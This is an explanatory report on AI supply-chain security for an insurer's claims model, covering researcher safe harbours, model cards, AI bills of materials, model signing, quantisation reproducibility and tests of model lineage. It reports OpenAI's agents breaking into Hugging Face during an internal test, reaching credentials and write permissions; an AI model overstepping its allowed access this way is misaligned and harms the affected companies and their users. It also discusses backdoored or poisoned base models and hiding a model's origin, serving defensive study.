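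Even a tester with permission may run into automatic blocks. Staff at Hugging Face, the hub that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, tried to analyse records of the attack with commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the requests were blocked because the providers' filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models (OpenAI, 2026). An insurer that sends thousands of malicious invoices to test its hosted model could meet the same blocks, or lose its account mid-test.

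### Safe harbours and shared flaw reports

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that rules written to stop misuse also deter good-faith researchers, who fear lawsuits and account suspensions. It calls on AI companies to commit to two protections. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from legal action if the researcher follows the company's disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, or by giving those who are suspended a proper appeal. The paper argues that companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute because the companies choose who gets in.

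Providers have legitimate reasons to limit security research. A request for attack code looks the same whether a researcher or a criminal sends it, and anyone can claim to be a researcher. Careless probing of shared servers could also expose other customers' data. OpenAI asks people to keep a flaw confidential until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, because early publication could help attackers.

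These are good arguments for vetting testers and for temporary silence, but much weaker ones for indefinite silence. OpenAI's CVE policy sets a target of three business days for acknowledging a report but no target for fixing the flaw.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules for testers, and disclosure programmes broad enough to include model behaviour. It also proposes a shared system for passing reports to every company affected, because an attack on one company's model often works on others.

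The same can be true of the software around the models. Google Cloud's *Cloud CISO Perspectives* reports that Google's researchers found and fixed previously unknown flaws in Vertex AI, the company's AI platform, and then studied similar flaws at another large cloud provider. Without shared reporting, a researcher who reports a flaw to only one provider does not help an insurer that uses another. The CVE Program has drawn up a pilot for AI companies, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, but it is for companies that discover software flaws in large numbers, which is a different problem.

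### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The insurer got its claims model from a public hub like Hugging Face, so a break-in there raises concern about the insurer's copy. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents' campaign ran from 9 to 13 July, but they did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July. The dates below come from Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

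| Date | Who | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials; no evidence of tampering with public models; effect on customers' data still unclear |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible, during an internal test |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | A detailed timeline; the extent of access to customers' content |
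| 28 July | OpenAI | The name of an outside product with a previously unknown flaw; access to four accounts on four other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI; METR and Redwood Research | A 37-page technical report; a 91-page outside analysis of events from 7 to 13 July |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion only three days after it ended, before it knew whose models were behind it. Its report of 27 July did not name the outside product. A day later, OpenAI identified it as JFrog's Artifactory, which other companies running Artifactory needed to know. OpenAI did not publicly name the four other services but said it would notify their owners, so the services' customers depended on the owners to tell them.

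At the end of July, it was still unclear when OpenAI realised what was happening. OpenAI wrote that its security team discovered the activity internally. According to a Reuters report that Forlini cites, OpenAI did not know its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's first notice. Both could be true, but neither gives an exact date.

### Could users check the models they had downloaded?

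Hugging Face's statements became firmer as it investigated. On 16 July, it said it had "no evidence of tampering" with public models. In a later report, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company said that the customer content accessed consisted of five datasets and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.

Dubach points out that the agents obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes distributed through its software supply chain, but Dubach notes that such findings cover only the records a company has examined. No public evidence suggests that Hugging Face was wrong, but users without evidence of their own had to take its word. METR and Redwood Research's analysis did not settle the matter because it focused on how the agents worked together, not on the hub's files.

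The break-in could not have affected a copy of a model that a user downloaded before 11 July and kept on their own disk. A user who had also recorded the file's hash could download the file again and compare hashes to check whether the hub was still serving the same file.

Someone who first downloaded the model later had a harder time checking it. They could compare the file with the hash on the hub, but an intruder able to replace the file might have replaced the hash too. They needed a hash or copy from another source, such as the model's maker or a company that had downloaded it earlier. That is easy enough to find for a popular model, but the hub may be the only source for a model that a stranger fine-tuned to read invoices.

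The 16 July notice advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. It gave no hashes or instructions for checking a model, whereas LiteLLM had published hashes for the releases it verified after its own compromise in March.

### Do providers fix flaws faster than customers would?

A large provider has a security team that few insurers could afford, and it can fix a flaw for all its customers with one patch. There is some evidence that this works. In November 2025 Google announced a flaw in Looker, a data analysis tool that customers can run themselves or rent. According to Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins*, the rented copies were already safe by then, but customers running their own copies still had to act. After the emergency fixes for the PHP programming language in October 2026, Google's services with automatic updates could patch some customers' software,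 while other customers had to redeploy theirs.

Customers left to patch software themselves can be very slow, as Liu and colleagues found with open-source language model projects. The patching workload is also growing. Epoch AI found that the number of new high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before April. A small company is probably safer leaving most of that patching to a provider.

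This evidence covers how quickly fixes reach customers once someone knows of a flaw. It is harder to judge how quickly providers find flaws. The flaw in Colab Enterprise lasted about seven months, and vuln.today lists another, in Application Integration, that lasted more than eleven. Both periods are far shorter than the typical delay before disclosure in the Python packages that Liu and colleagues studied, but two cases are weak evidence, and a flaw in a new service can't have existed for long. A flaw in a shared service also puts many customers at risk at once. One of the critical flaws in the table of bulletins could have let an ordinary user run code on production servers that customers shared.

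Almost all of these figures come from Google, because Google publishes dates. OpenAI may well fix flaws in its servers just as fast, but it generally issues no CVE records for them, so customers can't check. An insurer with enough bargaining power could ask for those dates in its contract.

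## Model cards and bills of materials

Few customers can negotiate such a contract, so most rely on the documents a supplier publishes for everyone. For a model, the main one is the model card, a short document that describes the model's purpose, training, test results and limits. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. Gebru and colleagues proposed a similar document for datasets, the datasheet, which describes what the data contains and how people collected it.

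People have to read a model card to use it, but a security team with thousands of components needs a list that a program can search. A bill of materials is meant to provide that list. Tools that produce one for a published model take much of their information from the model's card.

### What model cards leave out

Some models have no card. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no README file for 18.4% of 6,664 models on Hugging Face, where the README normally contains the card.

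Where a card exists, much of it is often blank. In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), four annotators checked all 39 entries of Hugging Face's card template for 500 popular models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. About 68% of the cards had no information about the training data, 85% had none about the training procedure, and 96% had none about bias, risks and limitations. For 23% of the models, the output was unclear. Such a model might answer "LABEL_1" without explaining whether that meant positive or negative, so a tester would have to work out the labels before measuring anything.

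The abstract also states that about 88% of model authors overstate their models' performance, which is more than the paper's evidence shows. About 60% of the cards gave no score, and almost none of the others identified the test data. The researchers therefore ran the models on three standard datasets of tweets, product reviews and financial news, and 88% of the models with a comparable score did worse than their cards reported. But a model that scores 0.90 on film reviews may well score 0.60 on tweets, and a card reporting 0.90 would still be accurate.

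The comparison shows that a card's score is a poor guide to performance on other text. The models' F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) averaged 0.74 on their cards but 0.41 on 1,000 Reddit comments that the researchers collected. Part of that gap may come from the comments, since the people who labelled them often disagreed. The insurer should still expect the stranger's model to do worse on the insurer's invoices than on the stranger's own tests.

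A thorough model card is also weak evidence that a model is accurate. Models with fuller cards were considerably more popular (a correlation of 0.62) but only slightly more accurate (correlations of 0.15 to 0.23 where statistically significant).

Many model cards include example code for running the model. *Understanding the Executability of Example Code in Hugging Face Model Cards* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65.98% of the code from 291 cards failed when tested. The main causes were missing information about required packages and versions, unstated assumptions about the user's machine, and libraries that had changed since the card was written. For example, *Fix*, a correction posted on Hugging Face, concerns code that used a plotting library the card never told users to install. That failure is easy to notice and repair, but missing version information does more harm when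 the code runs with the wrong version of a library, because the tester then measures something other than what the author released.

Test results on cards also usually come from a single training run. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined the cards of 300 widely downloaded fine-tuned language models and found none that included how often the same training recipe fails. According to two of the cards, the published model was the best of three attempts, so its score is probably higher than a typical run would achieve. An organisation that reuses the recipe on its own data may get a worse model.

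### The general minimum for software

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, including the components inside other components. In July 2026 the US cyber security agency CISA and 17 partner agencies updated their advice on what every such list should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 data fields. Nine describe the list itself, such as its author, its date and the tool that produced it. The other eight describe each component:

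- name, version and producer
- identifiers, which are codes for looking the component up in a database
- a hash of the file, and the algorithm that produced the hash
- licence
- dependency relationship, meaning which other component needs this one

The 2021 version asked only for top-level dependencies. The new one asks for every component, including the transitive dependencies that older lists could omit, so that recipients can conclude that a flaw in an unlisted component does not affect them.

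CISA also wants authors who leave out a field's value to state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. Scanners tend to miss copied code, but an author can list it as if it were a separate version of the original project.

These elements set out what a list should contain, and two file formats are widely used to record it. The Linux Foundation proposed SPDX in 2011, and the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit, started CycloneDX in 2017, according to *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025). CISA tells organisations to accept any widely used format, so the insurer can choose the one that suits its tools.

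*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) argues that existing SBOM standards do not capture the full complexity of AI systems. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) notes that both formats have begun to add information about AI.

The general minimum has two gaps for models. It lets authors leave out files that are not code, and a file of weights arguably isn't code. It also defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. The insurer's fine-tuned model runs without the base model it came from, so a list could omit the base model and still meet the definition.

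### The G7's seven clusters

CISA leaves AI-specific fields to voluntary guidance that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026. The cyber security agencies of the G7 countries produced the guidance in collaboration with the European Commission. It adds to the general minimum and has 50 fields in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Fields | Most useful for finding flaws | What the insurer could do with them |
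|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Timestamp; generation context; dependency relationship | Check that the list is current; see whether its author worked from source code or the finished program; follow links between parts |
| System level properties | 9 | System components; data flow | Find every model, database and outside service that handles a claim |
| Models | 13 | Identifier; version; hash; description | Match a model to a warning; check the file; trace its ancestors |
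| Dataset properties | 10 | Identifier; hash; provenance; description | Look for a dataset with known problems; see which datasets served for training and which for testing |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software; link to a hardware list | Match flaws in libraries and runtime software; explain numerical differences between machines |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls; vulnerability referencing | See which filters surround a model; find its producer's record of known flaws |
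| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics | Find robustness results |

The metadata cluster covers the same nine facts about the list as CISA's document, plus a dependency relationship, which the G7 version defines more broadly. One component can include another or be "largely derived from" it, and the second option can link a fine-tuned model to its base.

The models cluster also covers lineage, but as part of the model's description, alongside its abilities and known weaknesses. A person can read a sentence such as "fine-tuned from an 8-billion-parameter base model", but a program may not be able to trace the lineage from it. The insurer should therefore record lineage as a relationship, even if the description also mentions it.

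Several other fields can hold just a link to a document. For training methods, the G7 group suggests linking to a model card. If the card doesn't cover training, the list will be formally complete, but the insurer won't learn from it how the model was trained.

The dataset cluster helps detect train-test overlap only in obvious cases. It can show that a developer trained and tested on the same named dataset, but not that a fifth of the test questions also appeared on web pages in the training data.

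The guidance's examples do not include numerical precision, prompt templates or system prompts, but an author could add them under model properties or system components. The insurer has good reason to do so, because a missing template was enough to ruin the scores of two model files in Patodiya's tests.

The performance cluster includes security metrics such as robustness, but has no field for the attack used, the number of attempts or whether the attacker knew the defences. An author could enter scores from a fixed test and an adaptive test in the same way.

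For a hosted model, the insurer would probably copy published scores into this cluster, but those scores often lack the necessary context. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5, covering 118 benchmarks. For 202 of them, the source left out the temperature, the maximum reply length or both. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, three organisations reported scores for the model ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. An SBOM containing only one of those figures would give a false impression of precision.

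### A bill of materials for the claims assistant

The table shows a bill of materials for the insurer's claims assistant. The names and values are invented, and a real list would have many more rows.

| Component | Version | Producer | Hash | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimsReader | 7, 4-bit | The insurer | 9c41… | Part of the assistant; derived from ScanReader |
| ScanReader | Revision 4e7a | A user of the hub | 51d0… | Derived from OpenBase-8B |
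| OpenBase-8B | 2.0 | Developer A | Unknown | Ancestor of ScanReader |
| ServeFast | 0.9.4 | An open-source project | a83f… | Part of the assistant |
| ImageParse | 2.3.1 | Another open-source project | 7be2… | Part of ServeFast |
| LetterModel | Dated 1 September 2026 | Provider B | Unknown | The assistant calls it over the internet |
| Software that runs LetterModel | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Part of Provider B's service |

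The insurer has no hash for OpenBase-8B because it never downloaded that file. It could compute one now, but it would still not know whether the stranger had started from the same file.

Without the last row, a search for any server software would return only the insurer's own copies, and someone might wrongly conclude that nothing else was at risk.

**A flaw in the serving library.** Suppose ServeFast's developers announce that versions 0.9.0 to 0.9.5 let an attacker run commands on the server. The insurer's program searches for the package name and finds version 0.9.4, which is affected. Many tools search by package URL, a single string such as `pkg:pypi/servefast@0.9.4` that combines the ecosystem, name and version. The program can then follow the relationships to find every system that contains the library.

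The same search would find a flaw in ImageParse, which nobody at the insurer chose to install. The insurer would then also want to know whether ServeFast uses the faulty part of ImageParse. ServeFast's developers can answer in a VEX document, a machine-readable statement of whether a known flaw affects a product. If the flaw doesn't affect ServeFast, the insurer can avoid an emergency update.

CISA asks for a new list with every new build or release. If the insurer keeps the old lists, it can also look up what it was running on a past date, as LiteLLM's users needed to do after the March attack.

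**A backdoor in the base model.** Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in OpenBase-8B version 2.0. The assistant doesn't run that file, so a search of the running components finds nothing. The program has to follow the "derived from" links from ClaimsReader to ScanReader and then to OpenBase-8B.

The insurer created the first link itself, but the second exists only because the stranger named the base model, which many publishers don't do. Of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that 29.6% had a tag naming a base model and 7.1% had one naming a training dataset. The rate of naming a base model must be higher among fine-tuned models, because some of the models counted have no base. Even so, longer chains are much harder to trace. If three hub users in a row each fine-tuned the previous user's model, and each had an independent 50% chance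 of naming the parent, the insurer could trace all three links only 12.5% of the time.

A model's name may not be enough either if the version is missing. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) cites research showing that publishers derive a large share of models from a few architectures, without consistent version numbers or lineage records. If the stranger had written only "OpenBase-8B", the insurer would not know whether its model came from version 2.0 or an unaffected earlier release.

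A successful search also doesn't prove that ClaimsReader has the backdoor, which two rounds of fine-tuning might have weakened. But the insurer then knows which model to test and, if the researcher published the trigger, what to test it with, which is much better than having to search for an unknown trigger.

**A flaw in the hosted model or its servers.** Provider B may also run ServeFast. When ServeFast's developers announce the flaw, the insurer searches its records and finds its own copy and one row marked "Unknown". The insurer can ask Provider B whether it runs ServeFast, but can't tell from its own records.

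The result would be different if Provider B published the flaw with the affected service and dates, or gave customers an SBOM for the service. CISA acknowledges that providing SBOMs for cloud services is difficult, because the software changes so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both providers and customers. It suggests that providers could offer snapshots through an API. If Provider B discloses nothing, the search fails no matter how good the insurer's records are.

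The data flow field still has some value here. If the insurer has recorded that the assistant sends customers' names and disputed amounts to LetterModel, it at least knows what a breach could expose.

### How much automatic tools leave blank

Nobody is likely to write thousands of rows by hand, so the quality of these lists depends on the tools that generate them. Erfan and colleagues ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator reads a model's public page and files and produces a list in CycloneDX format.

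| Information | Share of lists that contained it |
|---|---|
| Model name, version and package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a source code repository | 58.7% |
| Training or reference datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with more than placeholder text | 0.2% |
| Intended use; evaluation metrics; ethical considerations | 0% |

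The generator also gives each list a completeness score out of 100. The average was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. These scores overstate how complete the lists are, because 20 points are for the basic structure of the file, which the generator always fills in. Nearly every list had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained anything meaningful, which a buyer would miss by checking only that the field was filled in.

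The zeros are probably due as much to the generator missing information as to the cards lacking it. Kadasi and colleagues found that about 15% of their cards had some information on direct use, so it would be surprising if none of nearly 98,000 models had any. A blank can therefore mean that the publisher left the information out or that the tool failed to find it, and the insurer should check the original page before deciding which.

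Better cards would still help. Lists for models whose cards named both a dataset and a paper included technical limitations 49% of the time, compared with 7% for models whose cards named neither. This is only an association, since publishers who write papers probably document their work more carefully anyway.

Other tools try to fill the gaps from different sources. *AIGen* (2026) extracts information from the records that development tools keep and uses a language model to help turn it into an SPDX list. The language model can interpret scattered notes, but it can also fill a gap with a plausible guess, so a reviewer needs to know which entries came from it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* proposes recovering missing details from a model's configuration file and existing tags, which could suggest the model's family. The insurer should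 label such an entry as inferred, because a configuration file may look the same across several releases.

The best time to make a bill of materials is during training, when the datasets, settings and files are all at hand. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, a tool that does this and signs the result. It cannot help with models already trained and published without it, such as the insurer's.

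### How widely organisations use these lists

CISA writes that SBOM adoption has grown since 2021 and that the tools have improved greatly, but it gives no figures. The change in its coverage rule suggests that it believes this, since it now considers a full list of transitive dependencies feasible.

AI projects seem to be further behind. Many of the open-source language model projects that Liu and colleagues studied had no file listing their dependencies, let alone an SBOM. Tools for AI are also at an early stage. *AIGen*'s developers, for example, have evaluated it on open-source projects but still plan to test it with an industrial partner. The G7 guidance was only published in May 2026, so low adoption of its 50 fields would not yet show that organisations have rejected them.

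Laws may push adoption faster than voluntary guidance does. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

### An inventory is not an assessment

Critics object that a list of parts does not show whether the parts are safe. For example, an SBOM could have listed the right name, version and hash for each of the broken model files that Patodiya found.

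Proponents of SBOMs accept that a list of components doesn't show whether software is secure. Allan Friedman, who led the US government's work on SBOMs, has long compared them to the ingredients list on a food packet. The list doesn't show whether the food is any good, but a person with a nut allergy can't shop safely without it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group likewise writes that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient by itself and has to be used with vulnerability scanners and security advisories. The French cyber security agency ANSSI says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that such a list reduces the time needed to respond to a flaw. CISA says the same of SBOMs in general, but neither agency supplies measurements.

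This reply is convincing for software libraries but less so for models. When a flaw in ServeFast becomes public, the insurer can identify the affected server in minutes, and the next step is usually to install the fixed version. Nguyen and colleagues found no comparable alert system for flagged models, so even with a perfect list of its models, the insurer has little to check it against. The G7's field for known vulnerabilities can link to a producer's database, but a stranger who published one model for reading invoices probably won't maintain one.

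More seriously, the list may be wrong, because tools copy what publishers declare and publishers are often careless. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a study of more than 381,000 Python packages, of which only 24% declared their licence in the form that SPDX requires and 23% had no licence information. Licences matter less for security than versions do, but the study shows how little information publishers may provide for a tool to copy.

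CISA says that SBOM data has improved enough for recipients to expect it to be correct, and that authors should fix errors promptly. But it treats methods for checking accuracy as outside the document's scope, beyond suggesting that organisations compare an SBOM with public source code or use tools that detect components in finished programs. A digital signature can show that nobody altered an SBOM after its author signed it, but not that the SBOM was accurate in the first place.

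The insurer can do these checks for ServeFast and ImageParse, and it can compare ScanReader's hash with the file on its disk. It has no similar way to check the entry naming OpenBase-8B as ScanReader's parent, because that entry is based only on what the stranger wrote on the hub.

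## Proving where a model came from and which model is running

Besides reading what the stranger wrote, the insurer can look for a publisher's signature on a downloaded model and compare the model's weights with those of its supposed parent. Some providers of hosted models also supply signed evidence of what is answering a request.

### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A free tool that uses the format, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), works like this:

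1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the release, which can include configuration files and datasets as well as weights.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. One signature covers every file, because changing a single byte of any of them changes its hash.
4. It records the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change or delete old ones.
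5. Before loading the model, the customer's program checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Publishers who use Sigstore's log do not need to keep a long-term key. They log in with an account at Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and a certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the customer's program checks both the certificate and the log entry. Publishers can also discover signatures that someone else made in their name, but only if they monitor the log.

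A signature would have helped anyone who first downloaded a model after the July break-in at Hugging Face, because an intruder who can replace a hash on the hub still needs the publisher's key or account to forge a signature.

The customer still has to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign an altered model with their own account. For its older Granite models, IBM publishes the exact email address that should appear. If the stranger had signed ScanReader, the insurer would know which account published the file, but not who owns the account or whether to trust them.

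The signature also protects only the files the publisher included. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes prompt templates and similar files but leaves the signed weights unchanged. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this because they expect users to edit templates and configuration files.

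### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue. IBM began signing its Granite models on Hugging Face with version 4.0, though IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing experimental. OpenSSF has worked with Google's model hub, Kaggle, on a prototype that builds signing into the publishing process.

NVIDIA's software compares checksums automatically, but customers have to check a model's signature themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells them to find a 64-character profile ID, look up the matching version in a file inside the software container, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and then run a verification command.

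The certificate in these instructions comes from the same NGC service as the model, so an intruder who controlled that service could try to replace both. A customer can reduce this risk by keeping an earlier copy of the certificate. For its newer models, IBM uses a certificate chain that starts with DigiCert, a separate company, and publishes the expected fingerprints.

Nguyen and colleagues found that few developers verify the models they load. Common serving software does not verify them either. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers across their servers, can reject a container image with a bad signature before starting it. But the model usually arrives later as a separate download (Kliukovkin, 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*). If someone has tampered with the storage, the server starts with the altered weights.

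Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe, a popular model-serving platform, check hashes and signatures in the component that downloads the model. In tests, hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1% to delivery time, whereas reading them again afterwards added as much as 53%. The proposal was still under review when the paper appeared. Even with this check, other software with access to the same storage could alter the files afterwards.

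### Signed weights and the quantised copies people run

Developers often sign full-precision weights, but people who run models on their own machines mostly use quantised copies made by somebody else, which the original signature does not cover. Whoever made a copy could sign it, but their signature would not rule out a backdoor.

A customer could instead repeat the quantisation and check whether the result matches the published file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantised models. Up to 148 had the necessary weights and calibration data available, but none recorded enough about the software build for an outsider to repeat the conversion without guessing.

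One of the missing details is how the computer rounds. Suppose a chip works to three significant digits and has to calculate $1.01 \times 1.01 - 1.02$. If it rounds the product first, it gets $1.02 - 1.02 = 0$. If it combines the multiplication and subtraction into a single operation and rounds only at the end, it gets $1.0201 - 1.02 = 0.0001$. Compilers for different processors differ in which method they use. A difference this small can change the scale that the quantiser picks for a block of weights, which changes the numbers stored in that block.

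Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, and only one matched when they used just the information on the model cards. When they added the rounding setting and the list of precisions the publisher had used for different parts of the model, seven matched exactly on x86 processors, the kind in most servers, and five matched on ARM processors. The same person published all four repositories, so other publishers' files may be harder to rebuild.

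The publisher also has to supply the calibration data. Recalculating it from the same text gave slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the 335 blocks of data in one model.

These problems look fairly easy to fix. A publisher could record the missing settings, and in one test, turning off the combined operation made results agree across both kinds of processor for all four file types. Turning it off had no measurable effect on the quality of the one model tested. Any mismatch would then be a sign of tampering, provided the checker used the same inputs. If results can't be reproduced exactly, the checker has to judge whether differences come from tampering. The statistical check that Liu and Tsai tried could miss random changes to about 0.2% of the weights, and it missed a targeted edit.

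An exact match does not mean a model is safe or useful. Patodiya showed that a faithful conversion can produce a model that barely works. An attacker can also design full-precision weights that behave normally until someone quantises them, and a faithful conversion would then reproduce the attack exactly.

### Training that nobody can repeat exactly

Training is much harder to check by repetition. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. Graphics chips do many additions at once and may combine them in a different order each time. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that such differences build up over millions of training steps, so repeating the training honestly produces different weights.

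A model can therefore have a valid signature even if an attacker altered it during training. If someone broke into a developer's training cluster and added a backdoor, the developer would unknowingly sign the backdoored model. An investigator could repeat the training on clean machines, but a mismatch between the two files wouldn't prove tampering, because they would differ even without an attack.

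Two frameworks are meant to provide evidence of how a file was made. In-toto is a format for signed statements about the process, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out increasingly strict requirements for such evidence. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA statement lists the system that built the file, the instructions and settings it used, and hashes of all the inputs. For a model, it could state that a particular training service ran a given script on a given dataset and produced a file with a given hash.

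Requiring a statement from the project's normal build service would probably have helped in the LiteLLM attack. The attackers uploaded the malicious versions directly to PyPI, so an installer could have rejected them for lacking that statement. But an attacker who controls the build service can obtain a valid statement for a malicious file. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that these frameworks only move trust from the file to whoever makes the statement.

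They propose checking the pipeline in parts. Preparing data, converting formats and quantising can all be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. An outsider could repeat these steps and compare hashes, and would rely on a signed statement only for the training itself. Liu and Tsai's results suggest that this is realistic for quantisation once publishers record the right settings. They also exactly reproduced an earlier step, the conversion of a developer's original weights into the GGUF format.

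The training step could run on hardware that signs a record of the computation. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a prototype that can attest to fine-tuning and quantisation without revealing the model or the data. The prototype can hash a dataset in a way that does not depend on the order of the examples, which helps because training usually reads them in random order. Cesarano and Monperrus say that hardware attestation does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

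Even a perfect record of training would not show that the data was clean. If a dataset contained the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments, the record would identify the dataset correctly, but the model would still have a backdoor. The record would help later by showing which other models were trained on that dataset.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

The insurer's bill of materials lists OpenBase-8B as the parent of ScanReader because the stranger said so. A statistical test can check that claim from the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-documented methods.

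The test relies on how training begins. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, and developers start them with random weights. If two developers train models separately, unit 17 in one has no particular connection with unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights, so unit 17 in the fine-tuned model usually still resembles unit 17 in the original.

To compare a layer with $h$ units, the tester measures how similar every unit in one model is to every unit in the other, using the angle between their lists of weights. A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. If $\pi(i)$ is the unit matched to unit $i$, the test statistic is the rank correlation between the two orders:

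$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

If every unit matches the unit with the same number in the other model, $r$ is 1. If there are only five units, and units 1 to 5 match units 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 in that order, the squared differences add up to 14, so $r = 1 - 84/120 = 0.3$. Two unrelated models would have a correlation of at least 0.3 about a third of the time. With thousands of units, a correlation that high would practically never happen by chance.

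The tester converts $r$ into a p-value, which is the probability of a correlation at least this high if the models are independent. The p-values $p_1, \dots, p_L$ from the model's $L$ layers then go into one figure:

$$X = -2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ln p_\ell.$$

For independent models, $X$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom, which gives a single p-value for the whole model. The tester can therefore choose the false-alarm rate. For example, reporting a relationship only when the p-value is below 1% will wrongly link about 1% of independent pairs. This guarantee is exact if at least one of the models was trained with a method that treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do.

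Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues tried the method on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design, and it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The p-values for four descendants of Llama 2 were too small for the computer's number format to hold, while those for four unrelated models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The test still detected the relationship when a descendant had received further training equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

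The test found 69 out of 69, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 4% if the pairs were independent. They are not fully independent, because the same models appear in many pairs.

Comparing the models' outputs directly was much less reliable. By that measure, one model derived from Llama 2 appeared less similar to Llama 2 than an unrelated model did.

### Hiding a model's parent

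Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its hidden units without changing its answers. The units then no longer line up with their counterparts in the original model, which makes the two models' weights harder to compare. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), shuffling removed more than 93% of the signal from a simple comparison of weights for four well-known model families. The paper proposes a signature based on products of weights, which shuffling does not affect.

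Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues also developed a more robust version of their test. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who shuffles the units has to move both sets together or the model stops working properly. The robust version matches the units between two models separately for each set of weights, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It identified every related pair in the experiments, even after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. Unlike the original test, it doesn't give exact p-values, but its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as real p-values would be.

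These tests require the weights of both models. The insurer could compare ScanReader with OpenBase-8B, as long as it can still download the base model. But a positive result would show only that the two are related. ScanReader could be derived from OpenBase-8B, or both could be derived from a third model. If version 2.1 of OpenBase-8B was a fine-tuned copy of version 2.0, both versions would probably test positive. The test also treats a model as independent if it was trained from its own random weights to imitate another model's answers.

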